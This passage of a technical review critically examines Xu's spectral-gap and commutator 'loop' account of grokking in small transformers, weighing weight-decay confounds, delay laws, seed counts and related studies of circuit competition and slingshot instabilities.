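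The 95% threshold is closer to the 90% that Xu uses for arithmetic, but it is less demanding in Dyck, where a network can get many answers right without counting properly. Depth is always odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, the first answer is always 1, and the last is always 0.

*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) found a similar problem with first crossings. It compared training algorithms by when they first reached 95% accuracy on unseen data. This favoured algorithms that reached the threshold and then fell back, and it reversed the apparent ranking of a variant the paper itself proposed. Xu's Dyck runs at η = 0.01 behaved similarly, crossing the 98% line 80 to 87 times each. One run first crossed it at step 900 but didn't stay above it for three checks until step 11,900.

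The contrast with arithmetic may also be smaller than it looks. Xu writes that the mechanism "operates differently" in arithmetic, with the first direction separating from the second before grokking. But the ratio of the two leading eigenvalues rises only from about 1.6 to about 2.0. (Because this ratio uses eigenvalues, it isn't directly comparable with the ratios above.) The single-task arithmetic runs stop soon after grokking, so longer runs might show the same late widening as in Dyck.

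### What alignment means in the Dyck network

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* reports that by the end of training, all four heads in the Dyck network's first layer attended almost equally to every position available to them. Equal attention takes an average over positions, which is a sensible way to count brackets. If an opening bracket is +1 and a closing one is −1, the average after `(()` is 1/3, and multiplying by the three positions gives the depth, 1.

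Attention is equal whenever a query gives every available key the same score, which requires no useful match between queries and keys. When C collapses in this layer, attention has almost stopped depending on what the symbols are. Xu interprets low C as W_Q and W_K settling into shared directions, but by this point the two matrices have very little influence on the layer's output.

Replacing the first layer's attention with a plain average would test this. The change should barely affect a finished network, and making it at earlier checkpoints would show whether the matrices still mattered when the network began to generalise.

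### How early the defect rises

The evidence on the commutator defect covers more runs than the portraits. Xu trained 13 SCAN networks at five learning rates and 16 Dyck networks at six. The stricter 98% rule applies to all of them.

| | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13 | 16 |
| Runs that grokked | 12 | 15 |
| Grokking runs with an earlier onset of D | 11 | 15 in the run-by-run results, 14 in the text |
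| Exponent α | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Lead as a share of the grok step, slowest learning rate | 97% | 96% |

Xu describes the SCAN result as 11 successes out of 11, but that count omits a network that grokked at step 2,500 with no detected onset. For Dyck, Xu gives both 14 and 15 as the number of runs with a positive lead. There are 15 in the run-by-run results, and refitting the power law to all of them reproduces Xu's exponent and goodness of fit, so 14 is probably a mistake.

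As in arithmetic, the lead is proportional to the grok step raised to the power α. Xu treats values of α above 1 on all three kinds of task as a shared property of grokking. For Dyck, the value above 1 depends on a single run, in which the defect rose only 200 steps before the network grokked at step 1,200. Without that run, α is about 0.97. Even with it, the standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is compatible with 1.

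An exponent above 1 can also arise simply because the defect rises early in every run. If the onset always came at step 1,000, a run that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17. The SCAN onsets do vary, but only from step 700 to 3,000, while the grok steps range from 1,700 to 115,000, so the exponent may reflect little more than the early onsets.

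This limits its use as a forecast. Xu suggests that once the defect rises, generalisation will probably follow within a window that the power law predicts. But the formula gives the lead only if the grok step is already known. At η = 0.0005, two SCAN runs had their onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

Xu also reports no false positives among the six controls, reasoning that none of them grokked. But a false positive is a run in which the signal appears and grokking doesn't follow, so the count should be the number of controls that showed the signal. In arithmetic, the defect rose substantially in some runs that never generalised.

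### Concentration of the weight trajectory

Xu measured how directly the weights traveled by repeatedly calculating, during training, the share of their path's variance that lay along its main direction. In Dyck seed 42, this share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87% to about 52%. In SCAN, it kept rising through and after grokking. Xu concludes that a fall in this share, unlike a rise in the defect, isn't a universal precursor of grokking.

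In the Dyck network, whether concentration falls before grokking again depends on the threshold. Xu dates grokking to step 2,900, which is 2,300 steps after concentration began to fall. By the 95% rule used for the loop, the network grokked at step 600, when concentration peaked.

Xu suggests that the SCAN encoder may settle first, which would keep concentration high while the decoder changes. Measuring the encoder and decoder separately would test that explanation.

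### Amplifying and suppressing the defect

Xu then intervened in training. Two changes were meant to amplify the defect: one large push along the commutator direction, and repeated noise at right angles to the gradient. Two others restricted the gradient to the main directions of an earlier run, either by deleting the rest or by penalising it. Xu compares the results with those for arithmetic:

| Change | Arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
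|---|---|---|---|
| Push | no effect | did not grok | about 50% sooner |
| Noise | no effect | about 32% sooner | about 40% sooner |
| Deleting the rest of the gradient | did not grok | 2.3 times as long | about 50% later |
| Penalising the rest | did not grok | did not grok | later |

Xu concludes that arithmetic is "rigid", Dyck is responsive and SCAN is in between, perhaps because a counting solution is easier to find than the circuits that arithmetic needs. However, the arithmetic networks received pushes every 50 steps, while the Dyck and SCAN networks received a single push.

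The SCAN speed-up is doubtful. Xu says that noise brought grokking forward by 32% compared with the fastest ordinary run, but that run took about 9,500 steps and the run with noise about 8,500, a difference of 11%. Both the 32% and the 2.3-fold delay fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps, so Xu probably used a different run or an average. The three SCAN runs in the main experiment, which had the same learning rate and no intervention, grokked at steps 6,500 to 7,200, earlier than the run with noise.

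The Dyck speed-up is more convincing because the push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to about step 1,500, earlier than in any of the three ordinary seeds at that learning rate. The delay from deleting part of the gradient is harder to interpret because the altered run grokked at step 4,500, within the ordinary seeds' range of 2,900 to 7,500.

Even in Dyck, it isn't clear that the defect caused the improvement. None of the five conditions used a single push of the same size in a random direction. With only 50 training strings, almost any disturbance might help the network leave a memorised solution, and the benefit from noise fits that explanation.

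Xu also infers that movement outside the main directions is necessary on every task, since suppressing it always delayed or prevented grokking. In SCAN, though, the penalty prevented grokking within the time allowed, while complete deletion only delayed it. If less of this movement always made grokking harder, one would expect complete deletion to have the larger effect. These interventions target the defect and the gradient, so they do not show what would happen if W_Q and W_K could not follow their usual path.

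### Is the signal "architecture-agnostic"?

Xu applies this phrase to the commutator defect. The defect can be calculated for any model trained by gradient descent, but that doesn't show it is informative for all of them. The evidence comes from three kinds of small transformer, which one researcher trained using closely related code and the same rule for detecting an onset. All the new runs that grokked had λ = 1. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that an early rise in the defect is common to these transformers.

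The loop can't be architecture-agnostic in the same sense, because it requires query and key matrices. Even among transformers, architecture can affect when the weights change relative to generalisation. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a measure of how many directions it uses substantially. In a transformer without layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors inside the network), 87% of the fall in rank was complete by the grok step. Adding only layer normalisation reduced that share to 25%.

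Truong's experiment doesn't measure the spectral gap of W_Q, but it has the kind of control that Xu's comparison lacks. Xu's Dyck, SCAN and arithmetic experiments differ in task, architecture, amount of data and sometimes learning rate, so we can't tell which of these differences alters the order of events.

### Later papers and larger models

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) later examined two larger models, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and a 51-million-parameter model trained on short stories. For these models, Xu took windows of successive weight changes and compared their neighbouring singular values, instead of plotting W_Q and W_K.

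In the smaller model, the ratio of the second to the third rose, levelled off and collapsed at about step 7,500 in all four seeds. Xu also calls this three-phase pattern universal, but its phases aren't competition, instability and alignment, and neither model was used to test grokking. In GPT-2, Xu used the ratio of the third to the fourth, which correlated most strongly with the loss on held-out text.

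Whether the ratio gave any warning of changes in the loss depended on the window size used in the analysis. With windows of ten weight changes, the loss changed first in both models. With windows of 20 in the smaller model and 30 in GPT-2, the ratio changed first.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* combines these models with the grokking experiments. Xu reports that all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with one of 24 without it. This is strong evidence that weight decay promotes grokking in these set-ups, but it doesn't test the loop. The one network that grokked without weight decay learned x² + y² late in training. Its path in the plane of g and C would be especially informative, since weight decay could not have shaped it.

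By April, Xu was emphasising differences between the tasks. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* divides them into three "universality classes" according to the main direction of recent weight updates. In arithmetic, that direction carries frequencies the network uses to calculate. In Dyck, it is partly related to the task, and in SCAN it is almost unrelated. Xu attributes the differences to how much spare capacity a network has, and predicts that large language models will resemble SCAN. But each class contains only one kind of task, so the classes so far describe the results without explaining them. Training Dyck or SCAN networks of several sizes would test whether changing capacity moves a task to another class.

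As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of Xu's loop. Truong cites the defect as an early-warning method. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, contrasts Xu's matrix commutator with measures that are taken from attention patterns and don't require saved weights. Verma used those measures on modular arithmetic, in transformers with up to 85 million parameters. Neither study plots the spectral gap against C. The Dyck and SCAN code is public, and Xu estimates that reproducing the whole study takes about 24 hours on one Apple computer.

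## Whether the loop tracks generalisation or weight decay

Xu's phase portraits compare networks that grok with weight decay to networks that train without it and never grok. The two-task example plots two runs with seed 42. The run at λ = 1 traces the loop, while the run at λ = 0 wanders and has a matrix commutator C about three times as high. Because the two runs differ both in weight decay and in whether they generalise, the comparison can't show which of these the loop tracks. The higher C may also only reflect larger weights. C grows with the square of the weights, so query and key weights 73% larger would triple it, and at λ = 0 no decay shrinks them.

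### The missing control

A network can grok or not, with or without weight decay. The arithmetic portraits cover only two of the four combinations:

| | Groks | Never groks |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | loop | no portrait |
| Without weight decay | no portrait | no loop |

Two of Xu's operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, could fill the gap at the top right. Xu trained networks on both at λ = 1, with three seeds each, and none of the six grokked, but the published phase portraits do not include them. The loop should appear in these networks if weight decay produces it, but not if it tracks generalisation.

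Xu allowed these networks up to 200,000 steps, more than 50 times as many as any successful single-task run needed. They are still an imperfect control, because the tasks differ and the networks may have partly learned them, with test accuracy of up to 78%.

### A signal in the weight updates

Xu's strongest reply to the objection comes from a different measurement, which does include the failing operations. Xu takes ten consecutive changes to the attention weights and makes each one a row of a matrix X. The singular values of X show how the changes are spread over different directions. Xu calls XXᵀ the Gram matrix and tracks the gap between its second and third eigenvalues,

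g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃².

This gap fell before grokking in all 18 grokking runs that Xu analysed, by a factor of 39 on average. It fell in only one of 18 comparable runs at λ = 0. That comparison alone leaves generalisation confounded with weight decay, but Xu adds that the two failing operations at λ = 1 showed no such fall. They also resembled the runs at λ = 0 in R, the ratio between neighbouring singular values at the sharpest break in the spectrum. R was about 3.4 for the failing operations, 2.5 on average for the runs at λ = 0 and 1.4 for the runs that grokked.

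This is good evidence that the updates show a sign of grokking that weight decay alone doesn't produce, but it is weakened because Xu's papers disagree about the one exception. The multi-task paper places it among the runs at λ = 0. In the paper on functional modes, Xu finds no decline in any of 18 single-task runs at λ = 0, but finds a decline in one of the six failing runs at λ = 1. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* describes the exception as an x² + y² network that grokked late without weight decay, whereas *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* counts no grokking without weight decay.

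The difference matters because a decline in a failing network at λ = 1 would show that the signal can appear without grokking. If the network instead grokked at λ = 0, the decline would be some of the best evidence for Xu's view, because weight decay couldn't have caused it.

The size of the decline is also hard to interpret. If every update shrank to about a sixth of its size, g₂₃ would fall 39-fold with no change in direction. R avoids this problem because it is a ratio, but Xu's table gives R's value early in training, so it may reflect how a network memorises a task rather than the later transition. Xu also suggests the decline grows with the complexity of the training, but it averages 28- to 50-fold for one task, 11-fold for two and 63-fold for three.

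### Why the updates cannot stand in for the loop

The update matrix records only changes in the weights, so two runs that made identical updates from different starting weights would have the same g₂₃ throughout but could follow different paths in the plane of spectral gap and C. The matrix also pools all the attention weights in both layers, and the query and key matrices of the first layer make up only a quarter of them.

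The two measurements suggest opposite trends. One direction comes to dominate W_Q in the alignment stage of the loop, but the leading direction in the updates is less dominant in grokking runs than in runs at λ = 0. Both could be true, but the result for the updates doesn't confirm the one for W_Q.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* reports that g₂₃ fell 33-fold in the bracket networks (Dyck) and 43-fold in the command networks (SCAN) during grokking. Yet when those networks first reached 95% test accuracy, the largest singular value of W_Q was still no more than 19% above the second. The signature of grokking can therefore appear in the updates before W_Q shows the loop's final stage. Xu logged the attention matrices every 100 steps, so plotting the failing operations in the original plane should need no new training.

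### Networks that memorise under weight decay

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, ran this kind of control for another property of the weights, effective rank, in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses. It equals *k* for a matrix with *k* equal nonzero singular values, and it falls as a few directions come to dominate.

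At λ = 1, 29 of the 30 seeds grokked. The remaining seed memorised its training data without generalising, as did six networks with λ = 0.1 or 0.3. Weight decay alone cut the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the network's ordinary (non-attention) layer to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked. This happens because the random starting weights use many directions and decay erases them.

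Unlike the first drop, the second had its steepest point about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Its timing tracked that step almost exactly across a range from step 6,500 to step 21,000. All the networks had memorised their data by step 250, so the drop was not a delayed effect of memorisation. From step 4,000 onwards, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in those that did not.

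However, six of the seven controls are weaker because they used λ = 0.1, which gave them only a tenth as much decay per step as the networks with λ = 1. If the delay before grokking is proportional to 1/λ, they would have needed at least 65,000 steps to grok, but the experiment stopped at step 25,000. They may have compressed less partly because they had received less decay. The seventh control, a seed that failed to grok at λ = 1, avoids this problem. Compared with it at the same step, the other λ = 1 seeds used as many directions before they grokked and far fewer afterwards.

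A fall in C could have the same two parts, one that weight decay produces in every network and one that comes with generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra saved weights every 250 steps, so g and C could be calculated for all 36 of their transformers.

Their controls also showed that some signals were not specific to grokking. The measured periodicity of the embedding rose before nearly every successful transition, but it also rose in all seven failures. The directions that attention writes to aligned closely with those that the next layer reads from, but they aligned just as closely in networks that never grokked. This alignment differs from the one in Xu's loop, but it shows that parts of a network can align without generalisation.

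Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether compression causes grokking by limiting the rank of a matrix from the start of training. They wrote the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. This change alone affects when grokking happens, so they compared each limit with a full-rank product. Limiting the embedding's rank stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. Limiting the other matrix to rank 32 made little difference, and tighter limits delayed or prevented grokking. They concluded that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. A similar test of Xu's account would force W_Q to have one dominant direction from the start and see whether the network generalises sooner.

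### The delay and 1/λ

The two-task results give another reason to suspect weight decay. Multiplying a grok step by ηλ, the fraction by which decay shrinks each weight per step, gives the total amount of decay up to that point. These are the results for multiplication, with η = 0.001:

| λ | Two tasks: grok step | Two tasks: ηλ × grok step | Three tasks: ηλ × grok step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,133 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
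| 0.5 | 16,200 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 28,267 | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| 0.2 | 45,067 | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 98,833 | 9.9 | 17.8 |

Below λ = 1, the two-task product stays between 8.1 and 9.9 while the grok step grows sixfold. The delay is therefore nearly proportional to 1/λ, though it grows slightly faster, roughly as λ^−1.1. The result at λ = 1 doesn't fit this pattern, but it also varies most between seeds. With three tasks, the product varies by a factor of only 1.4 across the whole tenfold range of λ.

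Xu divides the two-task results into a fast regime at λ ≥ 0.5 and a slow one at λ ≤ 0.3, with a critical value near 0.3. The product of λ and the grok step shows no break there. Going from λ = 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies the grok step by 1.74, close to the 1.67 expected if the grok step were inversely proportional to λ.

Varying λ is a weak test of whether the loop tracks generalisation. If weight decay controls how soon the network groks, any property of the weights that depends on decay will also change later when λ is lower. The collapse of C could then coincide with grokking at every value of λ even if their shared dependence on decay is the only connection between them.

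A better test compares seeds at the same λ, as Mehendale and Chopra did. In the three-task runs at λ = 1, multiplication grokked at steps 12,300, 15,700 and 17,900. If the peak of C moves with those steps, it is linked to generalisation. If it stays at about the same step, it probably reflects weight decay or some other part of the schedule. In Dyck and SCAN, the supposed peak stayed at the same step in all three seeds while the grok step varied.

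Runs with λ = 0 are a poor control because the product, used as a measure of time, stays at zero however long they train. By contrast, the operations that failed at λ = 1 were allowed to reach a product of 200, about ten times what most three-task runs needed.

### Theories based on the size of the weights

A theorem proved in 2025 explains why a delay of order 1/λ is plausible. It applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, when the weight decay λ is small. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach a set of points where the loss has no slope. They then drift slowly along that set in the direction that reduces their overall size. Decay alone drives the drift, so halving λ halves its speed. If the drift leads to a better solution, the network will reach it after a delay of about order 1/λ, though the theorem doesn't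 imply that test accuracy must jump during the drift.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a formula for the delay. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the weights. Without a gradient, each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ, so shrinking from V₁ to V₂ takes about

ln(V₁/V₂) / (2ηλ)

steps. In the proposed law, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) under plain gradient descent and to the logarithm of V at memorisation divided by V after grokking. Across 293 runs, the delay followed the predicted relations with λ and η closely. Using the law to predict the delay at the moment of memorisation gave an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds.

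The same group refined the formula in Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. Here a network generalises only after V has fallen to a threshold V*, and a measured constant κ corrects for the behaviour of AdamW:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ).

They set κ and V* from one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The delays varied 41-fold, and the average error was 17.7%, about as low as the variation between seeds allows. The error rose to 23.3% over a wider set of 46 runs that included other tasks.

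The two papers report conflicting results for AdamW. The first gives ηλ as the minimum rate at which weights shrink and measured 1.41ηλ. The second found that V shrinks at only about a quarter of the expected 2ηλ, or roughly 0.5ηλ, in one-layer transformers. The dependence on 1/λ is better supported than the constant multiplying it.

For two-layer transformers with layer normalisation, the measured κ is about 0.18. In the main one-layer experiment, V fell about 25-fold between memorisation and the period after grokking. With these values borrowed for Xu's networks, the refined law gives a delay of about 8,900 steps at λ = 1 and 89,000 at λ = 0.1. The estimate for λ = 0.1 is close to Xu's two-task result, but the one for λ = 1 is too low. Single tasks grok so much sooner that V would have to fall only about twofold for the law to fit. Calculating V from Xu's saved weights could settle whether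 its fall really differs that much between one and two tasks.

Under these laws, if the query and key matrices shrink along with the rest of the network, a 25-fold fall in V brings a 25-fold fall in C even if the matrices don't align at all. Shrinking weights alone would then make C collapse near the grok step. They don't explain why C first rises or why the spectral gap opens, so those parts of the loop are the more interesting evidence.

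### Removing weight decay during training

Truong and colleagues also ran a test in the first-passage study in which they either held V fixed or switched off weight decay at the moment of memorisation. None of the six altered networks grokked, while all three unaltered ones did. Weight decay, and the shrinking it causes, therefore helps produce generalisation in these networks.

The weights have to change direction as well as shrink, because multiplying them all by the same number largely preserves which answer gets the highest score. In the unaltered networks, the weights had turned about 48 degrees from their direction at memorisation when the network generalised, while in the altered networks they stayed near 12 degrees. If weight decay both lets a network generalise and lowers C, generalisation and the fall in C will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other.

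*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* describes the opposite experiment, in which Xu changed weight decay after a Dyck network had grokked:

| λ after grokking | Test accuracy | Size of the weights (√V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

The network kept its accuracy without weight decay, and Xu concludes that decay drives the later compression of the weights but not generalisation. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the network doesn't need decay to keep generalising. It can't show whether the network needed decay to generalise in the first place, and the runs with λ = 0 from the start suggest that it did.

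Xu also attributes a gap that widens after grokking to decay, but that gap is in the weight updates, not in W_Q. The reported results of this experiment include neither C nor the gap in W_Q, though both would be informative. Without decay, the weights ended up 2.6 times as large, and the network still got 97% of answers right. If the attention weights grew in proportion, C would be about seven times as high as in the unchanged run. Generalisation would then not require a low C, at least once the network has learned the task.

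Xu also separated the effects of the gradient and weight decay on the weights. Along the main direction of recent updates, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement in Dyck and 89% in SCAN before grokking. At grokking, its share dropped to 5% in Dyck and 0.2% in SCAN, with weight decay supplying the rest. Late in training, the gradient's share was still low in SCAN but had returned to 87% in Dyck. The late part of the path therefore seems to follow weight decay in SCAN, and less clearly in Dyck.

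In every grokking run and in no control, there was a moment when the gradient and weight decay pushed in the same direction. Xu therefore calls this moment the signature of the transition. But the controls had no weight decay (λ = 0), so it could not have occurred in them.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, which removes the confound. Prieto and colleagues (2025) traced many failures to grok at λ = 0 to rounding errors. Ootani (2026) recounts in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that training without regularisation can cause a numerical failure in the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and that this failure prevents grokking. Prieto and colleagues fixed it with a more stable softmax.

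The failure arises because a network that already gets its training examples right can keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger, which scales up its scores without changing its answers. Once the right answer's score is about 17 above the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient are then zero, and learning stops. On this account, weight decay can help just by keeping the scores small enough for training to continue.

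Xu's account predicts that if the spectral gap must open before a network can generalise, it should also open first in a transformer that groks without weight decay (λ = 0). The weights may be growing in that case, so C could rise even as two matrices become better aligned. The prediction therefore has to be about the normalised commutator, which doesn't depend on the size of the matrices. If the gap opened and the normalised commutator fell before generalisation, weight decay could not be the reason. If the network generalised while the gap was still small, an open gap would not be necessary.

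Xu's late-grokking x² + y² network is the obvious candidate for this test. Ootani's networks, in which two of ten seeds grokked at λ = 0, are unsuitable because they use grouped-query attention, so their query and key matrices have different shapes and C is undefined.

The 1/λ pattern also has exceptions. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network without attention, using squared-error loss. It reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,700 with λ = 0 and step 13,400 with λ = 0.1. The size of its first-layer weights rose from about 158 at the start to 726 by step 20,000, well after grokking. A theory in which the weights must shrink before a network can generalise does not seem to cover this case, and the norm-based laws were proposed only for training in which the weights contract.

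### When the weights settle

Even if the loop is part of grokking, its shape may change with further training. In the measurement audit, Truong followed networks without attention for 200,000 steps on addition and multiplication modulo 59. The effective rank of the embedding kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the grok step, and typically took about as long to settle as the network had taken to grok. On addition, its value at the grok step was three to five times its final value.

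Measuring at the grok step could also miss real differences. Truong held the overall size of the weights at several fixed levels. At two neighbouring levels, the effective rank was similar when the networks grokked (46 and 48) but far apart by the end of training (42 and 12). In some networks trained with ordinary weight decay, the rank settled and then collapsed a second time as the weights doubled in size.

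Xu's single-task runs stop soon after test accuracy passes 98%, so their last points may fall in the middle of such a change. The timing may also depend on layer normalisation, which delayed the compression in Truong's transformers and is used in Xu's arithmetic networks. If W_Q behaves like the embedding, layer normalisation could affect whether the gap opens before or after generalisation.

Whether compression seems to come before or after generalisation also depends partly on whether one counts the early fall that weight decay causes in every network as it erases the starting weights. In Truong's transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the compression was complete by the grok step. Mehendale and Chopra also left out layer normalisation, but found that 63% of the drop they studied came afterwards. They studied a different matrix and excluded the early fall. Their figures imply that,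 with that fall included, about 70% of the total drop was complete when the network reached 95% accuracy.

### What three seeds can show

Xu uses the same three seeds, 42, 137 and 2024, throughout these experiments. If the loop appears in all three runs of a set-up, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a loop in as few as 37% of seeds. This lower bound would rise to 78% if the loop appeared in 12 out of 12 runs, and to 90% if it appeared in 29 out of 29. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true of runs that share a seed.

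Ootani's experiments show that a few runs can be misleading. Ootani trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, using 300 seeds with one processor thread and then with four. Changing the number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors. This reversed the outcome for 49 seeds, some of which grokked only with one thread and some only with four, but the total number of successes was similar, at 74 in one case and 81 in the other. In earlier single-seed observations, the number of threads had seemed to have a dramatic effect. Two other apparent findings, that one task was impossible and that a graphics processor suppressed grokking, also disappeared in controlled comparisons over many seeds.

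Xu's networks are probably less fragile, since every arithmetic task that grokked at λ = 1 did so with all three seeds. But their timing can vary. With the same seed and λ, the three-task network learned addition about 5,000 steps later in one experiment than in another. A difference that large could change the order of events only a few hundred steps apart, such as the peak of C and the grok step for multiplication.

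A pattern found with a few settings can also fail to hold when more are tested. In the audit, Truong first compared five levels of weight size on addition and found a correlation of 0.95 between the level and when compression finished. With nine levels, the correlation fell to 0.29.

*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) gives an example of a stricter test of a general claim. Ootani fixed the criteria in advance, then tested whether three patterns found in small networks held in models with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters, using 12 seeds for each condition. Two patterns held. The third, in which moderate weight decay works best and stronger decay does harm, did not hold even at the original size when the networks were trained from scratch, because it had depended on the earlier training procedure. At λ = 0.01, the number of networks that grokked fell from ten of 12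 at the smallest size to one of 12 at the largest, perhaps because networks with such weak decay need more time to grok than the experiment allowed.

Fixed criteria for the loop would include a numerical definition of an open gap and a rule for determining when C peaks. Someone could then apply them without knowing which networks had grokked. The successful single-task runs take only a few thousand steps each, so training 30 seeds per operation would need little compute.

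## Competition, instability and alignment in other studies and other models

Many researchers describe grokking as a contest inside the network, a burst of instability or a late reorganisation. These sound like stages of Xu's loop, which Xu summarises as "degeneracy breeds instability, symmetry breaking resolves it, and generalization follows". But Xu uses "degeneracy" to mean that two singular values of W_Q are nearly equal. Other researchers measured different things, and several used models that have no W_Q.

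### Competition between circuits

In 2023, two groups explained grokking as a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the values at a few positions that the network has to identify. At first, the predictions came from a dense subnetwork that generalised poorly. Then the weights of a small group of neurons grew rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank, and the predictions came from the small group instead.

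Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for such a takeover. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient: it produces larger scores from weights of the same overall size. Weight decay therefore favours it in the end. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every example, while a generalising circuit does not. The two should be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

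The theory led Varma and colleagues to two new phenomena. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised falls back to low test accuracy when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network trained on a dataset near the critical size generalises late and only partly. Ungrokking would be a good test of the loop, because if generalisation depends on the alignment of W_Q and W_K, the two matrices should lose alignment as test accuracy falls.

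Both competitions differ from the one in Xu's first stage. Two circuits are equally efficient at a particular amount of data, whereas σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal at a particular moment in training. A circuit also extends through several matrices, so one circuit could replace another without changing the order or spacing of the singular values of W_Q. The two leading directions of W_Q could also both belong to the same circuit.

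### Competition between frequencies

Competition between frequencies seems closer to Xu's idea because it takes place within one set of vectors. A network trained on addition modulo a prime p places the numbers around circles, which can have (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 48 for p = 97. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues tracked the strength of every circle during training and found that all of them were present in the random starting weights, but only a few survived.

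Circles that were strong at the start, or grew fastest in the first few steps, were more likely to survive, though neither property determined the outcome. More circles survived in larger embeddings. Inspired by models of competing species, Ding and colleagues described the interactions between circles with linear differential equations, in which some pairs suppress each other and others grow together.

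*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines the same competition inside single neurons and proves a stronger result for an idealised case. If all frequencies start with equal strength in a neuron, the one with the smallest initial misalignment between its phases always comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine the outcome. In Xu's dated addition run, by contrast, σ₁ and σ₂ were nearly equal at step 1,700, long after the network had memorised its data.

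A short calculation shows why two equal singular values need not indicate a contest. Suppose that an embedding places each number t from 0 to 96 at the point

(cos(2πkt/97), sin(2πkt/97)).

The squares of the 97 cosines add up to 48.5, as do the squares of the sines, and the products of each cosine with its sine add up to zero. The matrix of these points therefore has two equal singular values, √48.5 ≈ 7.0. They are equal because the points are evenly spaced around a circle, and they stay equal no matter how strongly that frequency dominates the others.

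When two competing frequencies form circles on separate axes, the singular values come in two pairs, and the values within each pair are equal. Competition between the frequencies therefore changes the gap between the second and third values, while the gap between the first and second stays at zero. This calculation applies to the embedding, and W_Q could still stretch a circle into an ellipse. But a dominant direction in W_Q isn't evidence that one frequency has outcompeted another.

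Xu tracks the second and third values in the weight updates and finds that the gap between them shrinks before grokking. Xu interprets this as the top two values separating from the rest, but a shrinking gap means the second and third are getting closer.

### Instability: the slingshot

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) made the best-known claim that instability drives grokking, in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. It fitted its training data by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the last layer went through repeated cycles, which they called slingshots. In each cycle, its weights grew rapidly while the training loss stayed near zero, then the loss suddenly spiked and the growth levelled off. Test accuracy often jumped at the spikes, and without weight decay they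 saw grokking almost exclusively alongside slingshots.

Slingshots also appeared on images and synthetic data, and in several architectures. They occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with plain gradient descent or Adagrad. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raising ε made slingshots rarer and delayed grokking. At ε = 0.00001, the network had still not generalised after 500,000 steps.

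Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can grok without slingshots. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots help by freeing a network from the rounding failure that stops learning when its scores grow too large. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) gives them a larger role. On its account, a slingshot raises v, which shortens Adam's steps and lets training stay stable in the more sharply curved region where the generalising solution lies.

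Two papers from 2026 trace the spikes to rounding. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching*, removed the spikes by training in 64-bit arithmetic. Using 64 bits for the loss calculation alone was enough. Their explanation begins with the same failure, in which the probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1:

1. The gradient for the right answer's score becomes zero, but the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly positive. Together they should add up to zero, and now they don't.
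2. The imbalance makes the average of the output weights drift in the opposite direction to the average of the vectors that the output layer receives. Each drift reinforces the other, and both averages grow exponentially.
3. The growth eventually makes the network less confident about some examples, and their missing gradients suddenly return.
4. Adam has been dividing by a tiny √v, so it takes a step that is typically about 50 times as large as the one before, and the loss jumps back to the level of guessing.

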